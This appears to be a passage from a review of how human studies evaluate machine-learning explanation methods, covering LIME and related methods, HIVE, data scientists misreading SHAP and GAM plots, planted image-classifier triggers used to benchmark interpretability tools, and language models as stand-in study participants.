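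They tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, Decision Boundary shows edits that would flip it, and Prototype shows a similar known case. Composite combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with significant changes in bold. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

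| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about one, so both results need to be replicated. The 95% intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could also have missed useful gains.

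Each student first took the test without explanations, and this round served as the control. No group took the test twice without explanations, so seeing the examples a second time could also have raised scores. That effect was probably small, since several of the changes are close to zero or negative.

A correct explanation can still fail to help people. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was based only on the word "bittersweet". When that word and two others were replaced, the model switched to negative. The rule may have been true, but it didn't apply to a sentence without "bittersweet". Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

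Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people given actionable explanations, "placebic" explanations (which look like explanations but give no useful information) or no explanations. The groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session, but people with actionable explanations made the smallest errors, and people with placebic ones made larger errors than people with none. A tester who relies only on whether people like an explanation could easily choose an unhelpful one.

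### Agreeing with the model when it is wrong

A doctor using a model has to decide whether to accept its answer, which is different from predicting that answer. In an invented example, suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays, and three groups of doctors make a yes-or-no diagnosis for each X-ray.

| | Prediction only | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the model was right (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 76 |
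| Agreed when the model was wrong (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Total agreement | 74 | 90 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses | 74 | 74 | 92 |

Doctors agree with the AI most often when they see explanation A, which a developer might report as increased trust. But the doctors accept 90% of the AI's wrong answers as well as 90% of its right ones, and their diagnoses are no better than before. With explanation B, they agree less often but make much better diagnoses. A tester can't tell from total agreement whether an explanation is persuasive or informative, so they have to score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

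In a study of whether explanations help people, the control group should see the model's prediction without an explanation. A prediction alone often improves people's decisions, so comparing explanations with no help at all would credit the explanations with that improvement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) included this control. In an exploratory analysis, 24 of 80 people were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

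*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods with 950 crowd workers in 19 studies, scoring right and wrong predictions separately. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photos. In one task, people saw a predicted bird species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

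| Method | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

In another task, people saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heat maps were therefore least useful when people needed to overrule the model.

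Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Their study can't quite show this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and people may tend to believe a computer either way. A group without explanations would have had no basis for judging them, because the researchers had hidden the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

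Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the task was also artificial, because crowd workers aren't bird experts with a decision to make. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides some of the values that prototype models use and presents the patches differently from how the models use them. Kim and colleagues had simplified these explanations because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full version overwhelming. The simplification may partly explain the low scores, but a full explanation that overwhelms its readers wouldn't help them either.

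### Data scientists who misread their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested people much closer to the intended users. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of two standard tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so plots of the curves show exactly what the model computes.

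Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the task, most of them by altering the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as careless handling of missing values might do. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, but only four of the 11 people found it suspicious. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, people identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

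In a follow-up survey, 197 data scientists saw either real plots or scrambled ones, in which the least important inputs appeared most important. The scrambled plots lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but didn't significantly affect whether they thought it was ready for use, and most people thought it was. Depending on the plot, only 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately say what its score axis meant, and about half didn't understand the axis at all.

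The GAM results are the clearest evidence that faithfulness isn't enough, because the plots were accurate and people still misread them. GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did. But nobody in either study worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools helped people find more problems than they would have by examining the data themselves. The first study resembled the participants' real work, although most of them didn't know the dataset. In the survey, people couldn't explore the data.

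### Recognising a planted fault

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier and measured how often people could identify them. Four faults were triggered by small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Another four were triggered by visual styles, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole picture. The other four were triggered by ordinary objects, so the network might label a photo containing a fork "cicada".

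The researchers first gave 16 saliency methods images that already contained a planted patch, and most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did. The main test used nine tools that don't need such images. These tools generate or select pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the pictures resemble the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

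People averaged no more than 50% with any single tool, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They did best when they saw the pictures from all nine tools together, but not by a significant margin. No tool worked for the visual styles.

Casper and colleagues compared these results with random guessing. A better comparison would have been a control group shown pictures made from the network before anyone planted the faults, because some options may attract more guesses than others. Picking from eight options is also much easier than real auditing, where there is no list. Planted faults tend to be unusually strong, so natural ones may be even harder to find. All this makes the 50% ceiling look worse for the tools, although Casper and colleagues caution that failing their benchmark doesn't prove a tool worthless.

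### Language models in place of people

A language model can replace the human reader in many of these tests, so a tester can cheaply repeat an experiment thousands of times. This may save less money than it seems, since one of the HIVE studies cost $70 for 50 people. Kim and colleagues say that the harder part is designing the study and its interface.

*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to compare concept-based explanations, and presents the results as an approximation that can help researchers choose which human studies to run. But the language models may ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models predicted another model's outputs from only a description of the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of that model's outputs. Their predictions still scored above 0.7 for agreement with that model on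 several datasets. They were probably guessing the true label, a shortcut that Hase and Bansal blocked by balancing their cases. Telling the language models to imitate the other model generally lowered their scores.

Stand-ins can also perform worse than people. Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and people did better and more consistently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents, though those tests don't involve reading explanations. In the auditing games, agents often failed to use good clues, so a stand-in's failure doesn't show that an explanation is uninformative. A stand-in's success may not carry over to people either, because a language model can read a list of 500 features that a radiologist wouldn't finish.

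Before using models as stand-ins for people, a tester should check that the models rank explanations in the same order as people do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) checks this for 14 models on five studies, because earlier evidence came from a single study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives people and language models the same kind of counterfactual test.

### Is success on a task enough?

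Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that studies with people should measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, rather than whether people find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. They complain that researchers optimise faithfulness scores without checking whether better scores help anyone. HIVE supports this complaint with its finding that three automatic scores for how well a heat map locates the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

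*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also judges an explanation by its value for a decision, and estimates the most it could help. It reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive, and the explanations didn't improve their performance. This was unsurprising, because the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing.

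The argument against relying on task success is that false explanations can produce it too. An explanation that points to a real opacity could help a doctor make the right diagnosis even if the pneumonia network had responded only to the metal token. This would count as a success in the study, but the hospital would still not know about the token. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say faithfulness is typically necessary, but not always, for example when a user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular answer.

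A false explanation is less likely to do well on a simulatability test, because the task is to predict the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used this test. It gave language models' explanations of their own answers to other models, which then predicted the first models' behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which would, for example, raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models, but a false reason can also lead to accurate predictions if it usually coincides with the true one. For example, the false explanation that the network looks for opacities might still let someone predict most of its pneumonia scores at Mount Sinai.

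A tester who already suspects that the model relies on the token can tell the two reasons apart by including X-rays for which they would lead to different outputs, such as a clear lung with the token and a diseased lung without it. People who believed the false explanation would then predict the model's output less accurately than people who had seen no explanation.
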